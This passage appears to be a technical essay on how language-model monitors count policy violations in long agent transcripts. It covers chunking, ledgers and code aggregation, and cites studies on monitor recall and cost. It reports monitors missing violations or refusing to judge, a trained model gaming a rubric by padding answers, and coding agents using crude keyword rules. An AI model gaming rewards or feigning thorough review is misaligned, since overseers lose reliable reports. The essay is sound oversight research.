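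Accuracy fell as the transcripts got longer. The transcripts averaged about 287,000 tokens for the research tasks and 617,000 for the software tasks, and some were too long for several of the models to process.

Some judges gave sensible overall scores without finding the individual errors. On the software transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the human experts', though this figure is uncertain because there were only about 30 transcripts. A judge might be good enough to rank sessions by quality but far too unreliable to count the errors in each one.

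*TRAIL* doesn't show whether a judge finds a smaller share of the errors when there are more of them. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, tested this by planting one, three, five or nine security flaws in computer programs. Every original file had between 7,500 and 10,000 tokens, so differences in length can't explain much of the result. These are the figures for two of the five models on programs in the language C:

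| Planted flaws | Llama 3.3 70B: flaws found | Llama 3.3 70B: files with all flaws found | GPT-4o mini: flaws found | GPT-4o mini: files with all flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% | 53% | 28% |
| 5 | 54% | 16% | 40% | 9% |
| 9 | 46% | 5% | 30% | 3% |

The chance of finding every flaw in a file falls as the number of flaws rises, even if recall stays the same. If Llama's recall had stayed at 94%, it would have found all nine flaws in about 60% of the files. It found all nine in 5% because its recall fell by half.

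The models reported almost no flaws that the researchers hadn't planted, so nearly all the counting errors were omissions. Llama reported an average of about 1.9 flaws in files with three and 4.2 in files with nine. Its average count roughly doubled while the actual number of flaws tripled. Dividing every count by one average recall would not fix this, because the right correction depends on the number of flaws in the file.

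Recall didn't fall steadily in every language. In Python, Llama found 51% of flaws when a file had one, 40% when it had three and 59% when it had nine. Another language model added all of a file's flaws in one rewrite, which may also have affected the results, because the test counted any flaws it left out as misses. All five models are now old, and they had to answer with only a list of flaw types, so they had no room to work through the file.

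Newer models also miss flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), by a company that sells a security scanner, tested several versions of Claude on ten JavaScript projects in which the scanner had found 44 flaws. The best model found 81% of them. On the largest project, the best model's F1 score against the scanner's list was 40%.

The company used its own scanner as the answer key, so a flaw that only Claude reported may have been real. But nearly half of these extra reports appeared in only one of five identical scans, so counting flaws this way could give a different total each time for the same code.

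Counting becomes even harder when the text changes between reviews. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on 2,269 code reviews in which programmers revise their work over several rounds. A flaw may be new, still open or already fixed, so a correct count of open flaws has to leave out the fixed ones. The models did worse as the number of rounds increased.

None of these 2026 tests varies the number of errors while keeping length constant, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in *Beyond Single Bugs* remains in current models.

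### When criteria interact

Adding up separate marks assumes that each criterion contributes to quality independently of the others, which is often false. In the example of the baby with a fever, a reply that never mentions urgent care could make up the 10 missing points with good advice on rest, fluids and room temperature. A refund agent could likewise make up the points lost for an unapproved refund with a friendly greeting and a clear explanation.

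Alternatively, the judge can read all the criteria and give one overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this implicit aggregation, and uses explicit aggregation to mean combining separate verdicts with a formula. With implicit aggregation, nobody has to choose exact weights, and the judge can decide that one failure outweighs everything else.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides evidence that this matters. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions and rewarded it with the weighted sum of a judge's verdicts. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had agreed on and the training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

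The model had learned to write answers that were four times as long, which collected many easy points but buried the important advice. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 appeared only after more than 2,000 characters. Shortening the answers didn't solve the problem. When the judge instead gave a single score for the whole list during training, the model recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physicians' criteria.

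Supporters of separate verdicts can argue that the formula caused the loss. When the same researchers grouped the criteria so that a group earned points only if the answer met all of them, they recovered a third of the loss without changing any wording. They then rewrote each group as one description and added a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 36.8, recovering about 38% of the loss, and the score on the case-specific criteria reached 35.0. Grouping can therefore recover about as much as the single score while still showing which part of an answer failed, though neither method returned the model to its original score.

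However, a marking error can lose an answer more points when criteria are grouped. If a judge marks four criteria separately, with 95% accuracy on each, then 19% of the time it will wrongly fail an answer that meets all four, and the answer will lose all the points for the group. It makes sense to group only criteria that depend on one another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a less strict method, which maps the dependencies among criteria and adjusts each score accordingly before adding them up.

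Changing the formula doesn't always help. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared several ways of weighting and grouping the same verdicts, and none gave consistently better results. The two findings may be compatible, because a model in training can learn to exploit a weakness in the formula that rarely matters when a judge grades ordinary answers.

A single score also brings back addition errors and makes them harder to detect. If a judge gives a session 70 out of 100 and lists no verdicts, nobody can tell whether it missed an unapproved refund or detected it and deducted too little.

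Choosing the better of two answers is a holistic judgment too, and the number of wins can depend heavily on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges, neither of which saw a rubric, compared the trained models' answers with the untrained model's. On medical questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro preferred the untrained model 66% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 94%. On science questions, for which the researchers had trained a separate model, the figures were 1% and 90%. Adding up the wins correctly couldn't resolve the judges' disagreement about which science model was better.

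## Splitting the transcript and judging each part

If a program first turns the transcript into a list of numbered items, a missing verdict is as easy to notice in a monitor's answer as it is on a rubric. The model then judges a few items per call and never has to give a total.

### From transcript to records

In the refund example, the program gives each refund call in the tool log an identifier, from R001 to R400. It then cuts the transcript into chunks, always between two refunds. Cutting every 6,000 tokens would sometimes leave a refund call at the end of one chunk and its result at the start of the next, so neither chunk would show whether the customer received the money. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an analysis tool for agent transcripts that cuts only at safe points, such as after a tool returns its result or when the user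 gives a new instruction.

Each chunk goes to the model together with the rule and whatever the model needs to apply it, such as who may approve a refund and whether a failed attempt counts. The prompt asks for one record per refund. Part of the answer for refunds 81 to 100 might look like this:

| Refund | Customer | Amount | Approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R081 | C17 | $260 | none | violation |
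| R082 | C44 | $45 | not needed | compliant |
| R083 | C09 | $310 | agent mentions an earlier one | unclear |

The program can copy the customer and the amount from the tool log, so the model only has to supply the last two columns. The "unclear" label is for refunds whose evidence may be in another chunk. Without it, the model would have to guess whether the agent's claim about R083 is true.

Next, the program compares the identifiers in the answer with the ones it sent. If R087 is missing, it sends R087 again. If R090 appears twice with different verdicts, it asks for a new judgment. It discards any identifier that wasn't in the chunk. With these checks, the program treats a refusal as 20 missing records instead of a chunk without violations.

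This check takes almost no effort, and an accuracy score can't replace it. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a model returned no prediction for 2.9% of items with 10 items per call, 8% with 40 and 41.5% with 50. The F1 score stayed at 82% or 83% throughout, so it didn't reveal the missing predictions.

A model could return every identifier and still get labels wrong, for example by stopping halfway through a chunk and marking the rest "compliant". The company can make this harder by asking the model for a short quotation from each refund and having the program check that the quotation appears in the original text.

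Once every identifier has exactly one record, the program puts the records from all the chunks into one table and can start adding.

### How many refunds per call

Developers often set chunk size in tokens, because a model's input limit is measured in tokens. But chunks of 24,000 tokens can require very different amounts of work. One might hold 80 refunds of 300 tokens each, and another might hold 800 one-line log entries that each need a verdict. A third, from a coding agent, might hold two commands with very long outputs.

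Tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that the 800 entries are the hardest of these. The number of items mattered more than the length of the prompt, so they conclude that developers should consider item count when dividing work into batches, although the researchers didn't test batching itself. A sensible rule is to end each chunk at, say, 20 items or 20,000 tokens, whichever comes first. The token limit helps because monitors overlook more in long texts.

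*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on labels. Eight models classified 3,962 tweets that people had already labelled, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets per call. For six of the models, accuracy at 100 tweets per call was within 2 percentage points of that at one per call. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano lost 27 to 36 points at the largest batch sizes, partly because their answers were no longer in a readable format. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points.

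A two-point drop may be acceptable in a survey of tweets but not in a count of rare violations. In 400 refunds, it means eight more wrong labels, which would turn a true count of 12 into 20 if all were false alarms, or into 4 if all were missed violations. The drop was also larger than average on the test's yes-or-no question, whether a tweet was relevant, where most models lost 5 to 9 points at 1,000 tweets per call. Refund records are longer than tweets, and an approval in ordinary prose can be harder to interpret.

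Judging one item per call isn't always the most accurate choice, though. In more than half of the prompt configurations that *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tried with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at least one larger batch size did better. *SCBO* (2026), which used models to predict answers to social surveys, got the best accuracy from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with about 8 to 16 questions per call. Pipal and colleagues found a similar result in their own data, and suggest that seeing several tweets together may help a model decide where one topic ends and another begins.

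The other argument against tiny chunks is cost, because every call has to include the policy. Suppose the refund policy is 2,000 tokens long. The number of tokens the model reads is then

120,000 + 2,000 × (number of calls)

| Calls | Refunds per call | Tokens read | Share spent on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 122,000 | 2% |
| 4 | 100 | 128,000 | 6% |
| 20 | 20 | 160,000 | 25% |
| 400 | 1 | 920,000 | 87% |

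*Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) notes that the cost of the repeated instructions falls in proportion to 1/b when each call contains b items, so most of the saving comes at small batch sizes. Going from 1 to 20 refunds per call saves 760,000 tokens, while going from 20 to 40 saves only 20,000 more. The same paper found that the accuracy of three Qwen3 models dropped steeply when batches grew too large, so there is little reason to increase the batch size further just to cut costs.

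Output costs about the same in all four designs if the model always writes 400 records, which is 16,000 tokens at 40 tokens per record. At the prices Pipal and colleagues list for Claude Haiku 4.5, $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, judging the transcript costs about $0.20 in one call, $0.24 in 20 calls and $1.00 in 400. Discounts for prompts that begin the same way would shrink these differences if the policy comes before the chunk.

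A company with several rules can usually ask about all of them in the same call. In the tweet experiment, every model except GPT-5 nano lost at most 2.2 points when asked up to ten questions about each text instead of one. With 25 questions, seven models lost 1.6 to 6.1 points and GPT-5 nano lost 15.5. Padding a four-question prompt to the same length did not lower scores, so the extra questions caused the loss, not the extra text. For the refund company, checking three rules together means the model reads 160,000 tokens instead of 480,000.

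The best chunk size still depends on the model and the material. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested choosing it by trying each candidate size on a few documents and keeping the best one. On a question-answering task, five documents per size were enough to match the result of an exhaustive search for all three models. Using only three documents led to 2,000-token chunks for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 0.55, when 16,000-token chunks would have scored 0.63. Five transcripts with 12 violations each would contain only 60 violations, so this method could rule out a bad chunk size but could not distinguish a recall of 95% from one of 92%.

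### Violations that cross chunks

Splitting a transcript can separate a refund from its approval. Suppose a supervisor, while approving R018, also approves R083, a $310 replacement refund later that day. With 20 refunds per chunk, the approval is in the first chunk and R083 is in the fifth. The model judging the fifth chunk sees a refund above $200 and the agent's claim that it was approved, but not the approval itself. If the model counts R083 as a violation, the total will be one too high. If it accepts the agent's claim, it will also accept approvals that an agent has invented.

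Splitting can also make one event look like two. Suppose R040 is an unapproved $260 refund that times out, and the agent repeats it as R041. If the transcript is split between them, each chunk contains one unapproved refund, and neither shows that R041 repeats R040. If each record includes a transaction number, the program can match the two afterwards. The agent's later summary for its supervisor causes less trouble, because the program gives identifiers only to refund calls, and a mention without an identifier can't become a record.

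The program can handle the customer with three refunds of $180 if each record includes the customer and amount, but it has to wait until all the chunks are done before it checks the total. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance workflow that checks a $250,000 limit when the known losses are $210,000, then receives a document with another $75,000 in losses. The workflow never checks the new total of $285,000 against the limit. A refund monitor would make the same mistake if it checked each customer's total after the fifth chunk and never again.

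### Overlap, notes and summaries

The simplest fix is to let neighbouring chunks overlap. If each chunk repeated the last three refunds of the previous one, R040 and R041 would appear in the same chunk. This adds about 17,000 tokens over 19 boundaries. It doesn't help with R083, whose approval is 65 refunds earlier. Each repeated refund also gets two records, so the company needs a rule for when the verdicts differ.

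Xu and colleagues tested a 1,000-token overlap between chunks with Llama 3.1 70B on 128,000-token texts. The overlap made almost no difference to looking up a value or identifying the speaker in a dialogue, but the question-answering score fell from 0.63 to 0.54 with 16,000-token chunks. Overlap seems worth using only when related events are nearly always close together.

Another option is to carry notes forward, so that the model judging the fifth chunk also receives a list of open approvals and running customer totals. The model can then match R083 to its approval. But the calls have to run one after another, and a mistake in the notes affects every later chunk.

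Someone also has to decide what belongs in the notes. *Magnet* (2026), which looks for misuse spread over several sessions, argues that there is no principled way to know in advance which harmless-looking fragment will matter. This objection is strong for a monitor that looks for sabotage of any kind, but weaker for the refund company, whose rules already determine that approvals and customer totals matter.

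The notes may contain the right entries but lack the connections between them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) evaluates a checker that keeps a plain list of the data sources an agent has used in a session. Over 599 transcripts, the checker raised five false alarms and missed 37 violations. In the cases designed to be risky, leaks that built up over a session were one of the two main groups of misses. The paper suggests that more complex sessions would need a graph of where each piece of information came from.

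Summaries are the riskiest repair. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer's file contains a past loss marked "under investigation". A later summary keeps the correct amount, $180,000, but drops the qualifier, so an underwriter reading the file can't tell that the loss is in doubt. In the refund agent's case, a summary could turn "fine, but only this once" into "approved", and the monitor would then accept a second refund that the supervisor never agreed to.

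Checking each summary doesn't solve this if the checker compares it only with the previous summary, because small omissions can each pass the check and together change the decision. Kurady and colleagues cite an experiment on financial texts in which facts that give context fell from 25% of the source to 9% after one round of compression, and longer summaries barely reduced the number of changed decisions. They propose keeping the original text and going back to it before deciding. They acknowledge that this takes storage and time, and that repeating the decision from the original can take nearly as much work as making it without automation.

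A ledger, a structured list of facts extracted from the transcript, can reduce the amount of text this requires. Each entry has an identifier that points to the original, so the monitor can reread only the passages it needs. The records described above already form a ledger. To handle R083, the company could have every call also list any approval that might cover a refund elsewhere, quoting the supervisor's exact words. A second round would then judge only the unclear refunds, each with its original text and the list of approvals. If there were 15 of them and the list took up 1,200 tokens, the second round would read about 52,500 tokens. That would bring the total to 212,500, still less than a quarter of what 400 separate calls would read.

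The ledger should also keep the entries that the program doesn't count. Kurady and colleagues point out that if a workflow deletes a suspected duplicate instead of marking it, nobody can later check whether it really was a duplicate.

### Extracting facts first and judging second

*Paranoid Monitors*, by Yang and colleagues, found that suspicion scores became useless in long sessions and tested a ledger as a remedy. In the first of two calls, a model reads the full transcript and extracts the facts that bear on one rule into a ledger, such as the instruction about whom to pay and the recipient the agent actually paid. In the second, a model sees only the ledger and gives the session a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

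On sessions of more than 50,000 tokens, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's average scores for rule-breaking and harmless sessions rose from about 0 to above 1.5 for most of the four kinds of violation. All seven Claude models improved at checking restrictions, such as a user's instruction to spend from only one budget.

The ledger also avoided refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to judge most sessions in which an agent split up a large payment, but it processed them when the prompt presented the job as extracting entries from a log. The prompt also described the transcript as synthetic and made for testing, which a company couldn't truthfully write about its own records, so presenting the job as extraction may not be enough on its own.

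Results were weaker for the split payments themselves. Yang and colleagues suggest that the neutral list sometimes didn't show the second model that anything was wrong. Their prompts may also have contributed. For the other three kinds of violation, the first model had to end its ledger with "pass" or "fail", so the second model mostly had to turn a verdict into a score. For split payments, the first model listed recipients and amounts without a verdict, and the second model's instructions gave no limit to compare them with. A reader who doesn't know about the $500 limit has no reason to object to three $180 refunds to one customer. The refund company could avoid the problem by having a program apply the limit to the ledger.

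The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the more complex checks. A model can't list the relevant payments in a ledger if it can't find them in a long session.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of separating the two steps, because the one-step monitor had only a general instruction while the ledger prompts described the exact check to make. A one-step monitor with the same specific rule might have closed part of the gap. The ledger method also reads the whole session once for every rule, so three rules would mean reading the refund transcript three times. Extracting facts chunk by chunk should help with long transcripts and reduce compute, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

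### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Xu and colleagues separate the losses from splitting into three factors. Each is the share of the ideal score that survives one stage:

share kept = (after cutting) × (after merging) × (after reading the chunks)

Suppose splitting the transcript loses 5% of the score because some evidence spans chunks, merging the results keeps 98% of what remains, and the model's reading errors leave 90% of that. The system then keeps about 84% of the score. Reading the whole transcript at once avoids the losses from splitting and merging, so it scores higher if the model's reading errors alone leave more than 84%. The paper shows that splitting must score higher beyond some length if the losses from reading the whole text grow faster than its length. That condition is an assumption, and the length at which it starts to matter is probably greater for current models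 than for those in the experiments, which date from 2024.

These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 70B on texts of 128,000 tokens:

| Task | Whole text | Chunks of 1,000 | Chunks of 16,000 | Chunks of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 15% | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 9% | 47% | 57% | 39% |
| Work out who is speaking | 18% | 4% | 7% | 17% |

On the number task, the split Llama model also beat GPT-4o, which scored 33% when reading the whole text. Merging worked because each call returned enough information to combine. To find the second-smallest number overall, the model has to report the two smallest numbers from every chunk. Reporting only the second-smallest from each could miss the answer. On the task of identifying a masked speaker, splitting the dialogue into small chunks did much worse than reading it whole, because the clues are spread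 throughout.

Counting unapproved refunds is closer to the number task, as long as each approval is near its refund. Working out why an agent went wrong is more like identifying the speaker. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this on logs of failed work by teams of agents. Models had to name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive mistake happened. The results below are for GPT-4o on the logs of a hand-built team:

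| Method | Tokens | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% |
| Repeated halving | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| Whole log, then that agent's steps | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% |

Reading the whole transcript at once was best for identifying which agent made the mistake, which requires comparing all the agents' behaviour, while reading step by step was better for locating the mistake. Combining the two methods gave the best result but cost almost nine times as much as reading the whole transcript at once.

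On longer logs, plain splitting lost even its advantage in locating the step. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step in 7.6% of runs when reading the whole log, 5.3% when reading step by step and 3.4% when repeatedly halving the log. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a sample of 200 runs, but reading the whole log still worked best, at 17%, compared with 15.5% for halving and 13% for reading step by step.

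Part of the reason may be that the step-by-step method, as Zhang, Yin and colleagues designed it, stops at the first step it considers a mistake. A model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps has a 37% chance of judging 100 of them without a false alarm. A counting monitor doesn't stop, so a false alarm adds one to the total and doesn't affect the other verdicts. The task is also hard for people. In LongRCA Bench, two annotators of the same run chose the same step only 40% of the time.

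In the best method in that benchmark, a model summarises each segment and proposes suspicious steps. The program then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with earlier instructions from one agent to another, and a final model call compares them. This method found the exact step in 24.1% of the runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 30% of the sample with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers didn't give all the methods the same token budget, so extra reading may explain some of the gain.

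None of these studies had models count violations, but Zhang, Yin and colleagues added up their results. Every method was wrong about most individual steps, yet all of them correctly identified which agent in the hand-built team was most often to blame. A company may therefore be able to identify its most common kind of violation from labels that are too unreliable for an exact count.

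## Having code do the adding

Once every refund has a record with an identifier, a program can compute the totals. The company has to decide which entries the program can fill in from the log and which need a model's judgment.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Is the refund above $200? | Code, from the amount |
| Did the payment go through? | Code, from the tool's result |
| Do two log entries describe one payment? | Code, from the transaction number |
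| Did the refund come before or after an update? | Code, from the date |
| Has the customer received more than $500? | Code, from customer numbers and amounts |
| Does "fine, but only this once" approve this refund? | A model |
| Do two requests sound like the same writer? | A model |

Running the code first leaves the model fewer refunds to judge. Suppose 40 of the 400 refunds are above $200. Only those can break the approval rule, so the model judges 40 refunds instead of 400. At a 1% false positive rate, judging all 388 compliant refunds would produce about four false violations, while judging only the 28 compliant ones above $200 would produce about 0.3. The real gain is probably smaller, because a model is unlikely to raise many false alarms about $45 refunds.

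### A program for the refund transcript

A sub-call is a call to a language model that a program makes, usually on one chunk or item. In this sketch, `ask_model` makes one sub-call for each refund above $200:

```
refunds   = successful refund calls in the tool log
refunds   = keep one entry per transaction number
approvals = all messages from supervisors
paid      = empty table    # customer  -> dollars
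verdicts  = empty table    # refund ID -> verdict

for each refund r in refunds:
    paid[r.customer] += r.amount
    if r.amount > 200:
        verdicts[r.id] = ask_model(approval_rule, r.text, approvals)

violations = IDs with the verdict "not approved"
unclear    = IDs with any verdict except "approved" or "not approved"
over_limit = customers with paid > 500

report count(violations), unclear, over_limit
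if count(violations) > 10: request human review
```

The first two lines deal with duplicates. If R040 timed out and only its repeat, R041, went through, the program drops R040. If both went through, they have different transaction numbers, so both stay on the list.

The code doesn't send the model the customer with three $180 refunds, because none of them is above $200, but it still puts that customer on the `over_limit` list because the refunds total $540. It does send R083, whose approval appears 65 refunds earlier. The sub-call also includes the supervisors' messages, so the model has what it needs to find the approval.

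Because `verdicts` holds one entry per identifier, asking about the same refund again replaces the old answer instead of counting the refund twice. Refusals and garbled answers end up in `unclear`. If the program found 10 violations and 2 unclear refunds, and the other verdicts were right, the true number could be 10, 11 or 12. A person would have to check those two before the company could skip the review.

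If each of the 40 sub-calls contains a 2,000-token policy, a 300-token record and 1,200 tokens of supervisors' messages, the model reads 40 × 3,500 = 140,000 tokens. That is slightly less than the 160,000 tokens it would read if it judged all 400 refunds in chunks of 20.

Programs also have errors, and they tend to repeat them. For example, a program that compares amounts as text ranks "90" above "200" and would send the wrong refunds to the model in every session. The company can catch most such bugs by running the program on a short log whose totals it already knows.

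### Code compared with a running estimate

A model has to generate far more text to write a program than to give an answer. Song and colleagues measured the benefit of this extra text by comparing programs with their compact summary of identities, which ordinary software updates as the model reads. The model then receives the resulting estimate without having to write any code.

The test had 1,200 questions based on OOLONG's synthetic records. Each question gave a rule and two options, such as "Handle Immediately" if more than 100 users reported an error and "Continue Monitoring" otherwise.

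| Model | Method | Correct | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | Running estimate | 91.1% | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | Program | 100% | 1,260 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | Running estimate | 99.3% | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | Program | 100% | 209 |

Both methods started from structured records with the correct labels, so the perfect scores apply to adding and not to judging.

The estimates caused only part of Qwen's errors. On a larger set of 3,969 questions, Qwen chose the correct action 89.0% of the time with the estimate and 93.0% with the exact total. It therefore chose wrongly 7% of the time even when it had the right number and the rule, while Gemma made no such mistakes. This is a reason to have code also compare the total with the threshold, as the last line of the refund program does.

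For a company with fixed rules, the extra tokens hardly matter. At Claude Haiku 4.5's price of $5 per million output tokens, 1,260 tokens cost about 0.6 cents, and the company can reuse the program for every session. The running estimate makes more sense when memory is limited or there is no safe place to run model-written code.

### Letting the model write the program

The refund program works because the company knows its rules and the format of its log. Someone investigating unfamiliar transcripts may have a new question every hour and no program that answers it. In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed recursive language models, in which the model writes the program itself. They work like this:

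1. The software stores the full text as a variable in a Python session, which keeps its variables from one piece of code to the next.
2. The main model receives the question, the length of the text, a short excerpt and instructions for reaching the rest. It does not receive the full text.
3. The model writes code to inspect the text, for example by printing the first few lines or splitting it into entries.
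4. The software runs the code and returns only a shortened version of the output, so the text never fills up the model's context.
5. The model writes code that makes sub-calls on parts of the text, often inside a loop, and stores the answers in variables.
6. When the model marks a variable as the final answer, the software returns its contents.

In one run, the model Qwen3-Coder had a file of 787 general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user number. It printed the first 500 characters, split the file into lines and sent them to sub-calls in batches of 100, asking for each question's category. Code then combined the answers.

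The loop in step 5 makes this practical for long lists. Some agents have to write out every sub-call as a separate instruction, which limits them to a handful. A loop takes two lines of code whether there are 400 refunds or 4,000.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 50 OOLONG questions with texts of 131,000 tokens. They also tested it on 20 questions with texts of 32,000 tokens, where each answer is a list of matching pairs of users. In the GPT-5 versions, the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls.

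| Method | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text directly | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code without sub-calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of sub-calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On OOLONG, GPT-5 did worse with code alone than when it read the text directly. The task requires categorizing each entry, and without sub-calls the program could only look for keywords. With one level of sub-calls, GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than when it read the text directly. On 50 questions, that is equivalent to six more right answers, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

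On the pairs task, GPT-5's score rose from 0.1 to 43.9 with code and no sub-calls, probably in large part because code can write out a very long list. One run's answer contained 10,731 pairs. Using code also reduces the number of judgments. A model labels each entry once and code finds all the pairs of users whose labels match, so the number of judgments grows in proportion to the text, even though the number of pairs grows much faster.

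This shortcut works only for properties that a model can label one entry at a time. Judging whether two refund requests sound like the same writer requires reading both, so a company looking for customers who use several names could still need up to 79,800 comparisons.

The method can also reintroduce the adding errors it is supposed to prevent. The standard instructions for the main model include an example in which sub-calls on separate chunks report how many jobs a man had, and another model call works out the total. This is reasonable for jobs because two chunks may describe the same job in different words. When refunds have identifiers, the program should do the adding.

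An OOLONG question cost an average of $0.43 with one level of sub-calls and $0.14 with direct reading. A few runs that went badly account for much of the difference. Across the tests, the median run cost less than the median direct answer.

### More levels of sub-calls

With two or more levels, a sub-call gets its own Python session and can make further sub-calls. This helped GPT-5 slightly on OOLONG and a lot on pairs, but Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48 to 26. Zhang and colleagues explain that Qwen3-Coder often writes code with syntax errors, and that extra levels spread these errors to the sub-calls.

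Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the experiment with two other models and also found that a second level lowered scores. DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 42.1 to 33.7 on OOLONG, and Kimi K2 fell from 60 to 55. But each score comes from a single run of 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop amounts to less than two questions and Kimi's to one.

DeepSeek's rise from 0 with direct reading to 42.1 in Wang's comparison overstates the improvement, because when reading directly it had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Kimi scored 86.6 with direct reading, far more than with sub-calls. The texts in this test had at most about 65,000 tokens, and a strong model may do better by reading texts of that length directly.

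The delays are much clearer. On a simple search for a hidden number, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds with direct reading, 89.3 seconds with one level and 344.5 seconds with two. The software causes part of the delay by making sub-calls one after another instead of in parallel.

Some tasks benefit from more levels of delegation. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models to delegate. The models used many levels for crafting tasks in which each object requires other objects, but nearly all successful runs on OOLONG's real transcripts used only one. Counting refunds is similar to the OOLONG task because each refund is short enough for one sub-call to judge.

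### Giving each sub-call its own tools

With one level of sub-calls, the models the program calls can only read text and answer. *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, a June 2026 study by employees of PricewaterhouseCoopers, replaced them with full agents that can open files, search and run code. A parent agent writes a script that starts these agents in parallel. Each agent writes its result to a file as a structured record, and the script combines the records.

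These are the scores on its 199 questions from OOLONG's synthetic half:

| Method | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text directly | GPT-5 | 59.22% |
| Recursive language model | GPT-5 | 64.38% |
| Codex, a coding agent | GPT-5 | 71.75% |
| Recursive agents | GPT-5 | 81.36% |
| Recursive agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.77% |

The first three scores come from an earlier study, *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the text as a file and let it choose how to process it. The study drew 200 questions, whose texts averaged 536,000 tokens. The texts in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* averaged 629,000 tokens, so the two studies may have used different questions, although the later paper describes the sets as the same.

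The gain over Codex is therefore less certain than it looks. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 14.8 points for the gain, but that interval treats Codex's 71.75% as exact. If Codex's score is about as uncertain as the score it is compared with, the interval widens to roughly 2 to 17 points. Nobody tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these questions without the recursive agents, so it isn't clear how much of its 89.77% comes from the method rather than the model.

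The lowest score in the table isn't a pure one-pass result either, because GPT-5 read texts longer than 200,000 tokens in overlapping windows and then merged its answers. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* also describes recursive language models as unable to run code, although they work by running code.

For a monitor that counts violations, the overall score is too optimistic. With GPT-5, the recursive agents scored between 86% and 90% on questions about labels, users and comparisons, but 69.33% on the 59 questions with a numerical answer. The paper attributes this to OOLONG's strict scoring of numbers. But the agents would have scored 75% if every count had been off by one, so some counts must have been off by more. The average doesn't show whether the agents made many small errors or a few very large ones.

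Long texts also remained harder. GPT-5 scored 92.3% at 64,000 tokens, 73.3% at 131,000, and between 53.3% and 80% on longer texts. Each figure is based on about 15 questions.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* doesn't report what its method cost. In the earlier study, Codex cost $0.19 per question on the synthetic half, compared with $0.92 for the recursive language model and $1.42 for reading the text directly. On transcripts of the *Dungeons & Dragons* show, Codex scored only 33.73, though that beat the recursive language model (23.07) and direct reading (22.45).

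### Keyword rules in place of judgment

Codex was cheap partly because it often didn't have a model read the entries. One question asked which user had the most contradictions among 1,772 pairs of sentences. Cao and colleagues show that Codex wrote a rule that marked a pair as a contradiction if the second sentence contained "no", "not" or "never". Codex then looked at the results and added more patterns. As printed in the paper, the rule would also match the letters "no" in "know" and "another".

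A refund monitor that searched for the word "approved" would count "not approved" as an approval and miss "fine, but only this once". Even if code added up these verdicts correctly, the total would be unreliable.

Search patterns in the log are a good way to find refund calls in a fixed format, but missing sub-calls are a warning sign. If 40 refunds need a judgment and the log contains no model calls about any of them, a keyword rule must have made the decisions. Such runs also tend to be fast. Gandhi and colleagues trained one agent to work alone on the *Dungeons & Dragons* transcripts, and it came to rely on patterns. An agent that delegated the reading took an average of 175.4 seconds on questions where both agents scored points, while the agent working alone took 12.6 seconds. Over all the questions, the faster agent was much less accurate.

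### Answers that bypass the program

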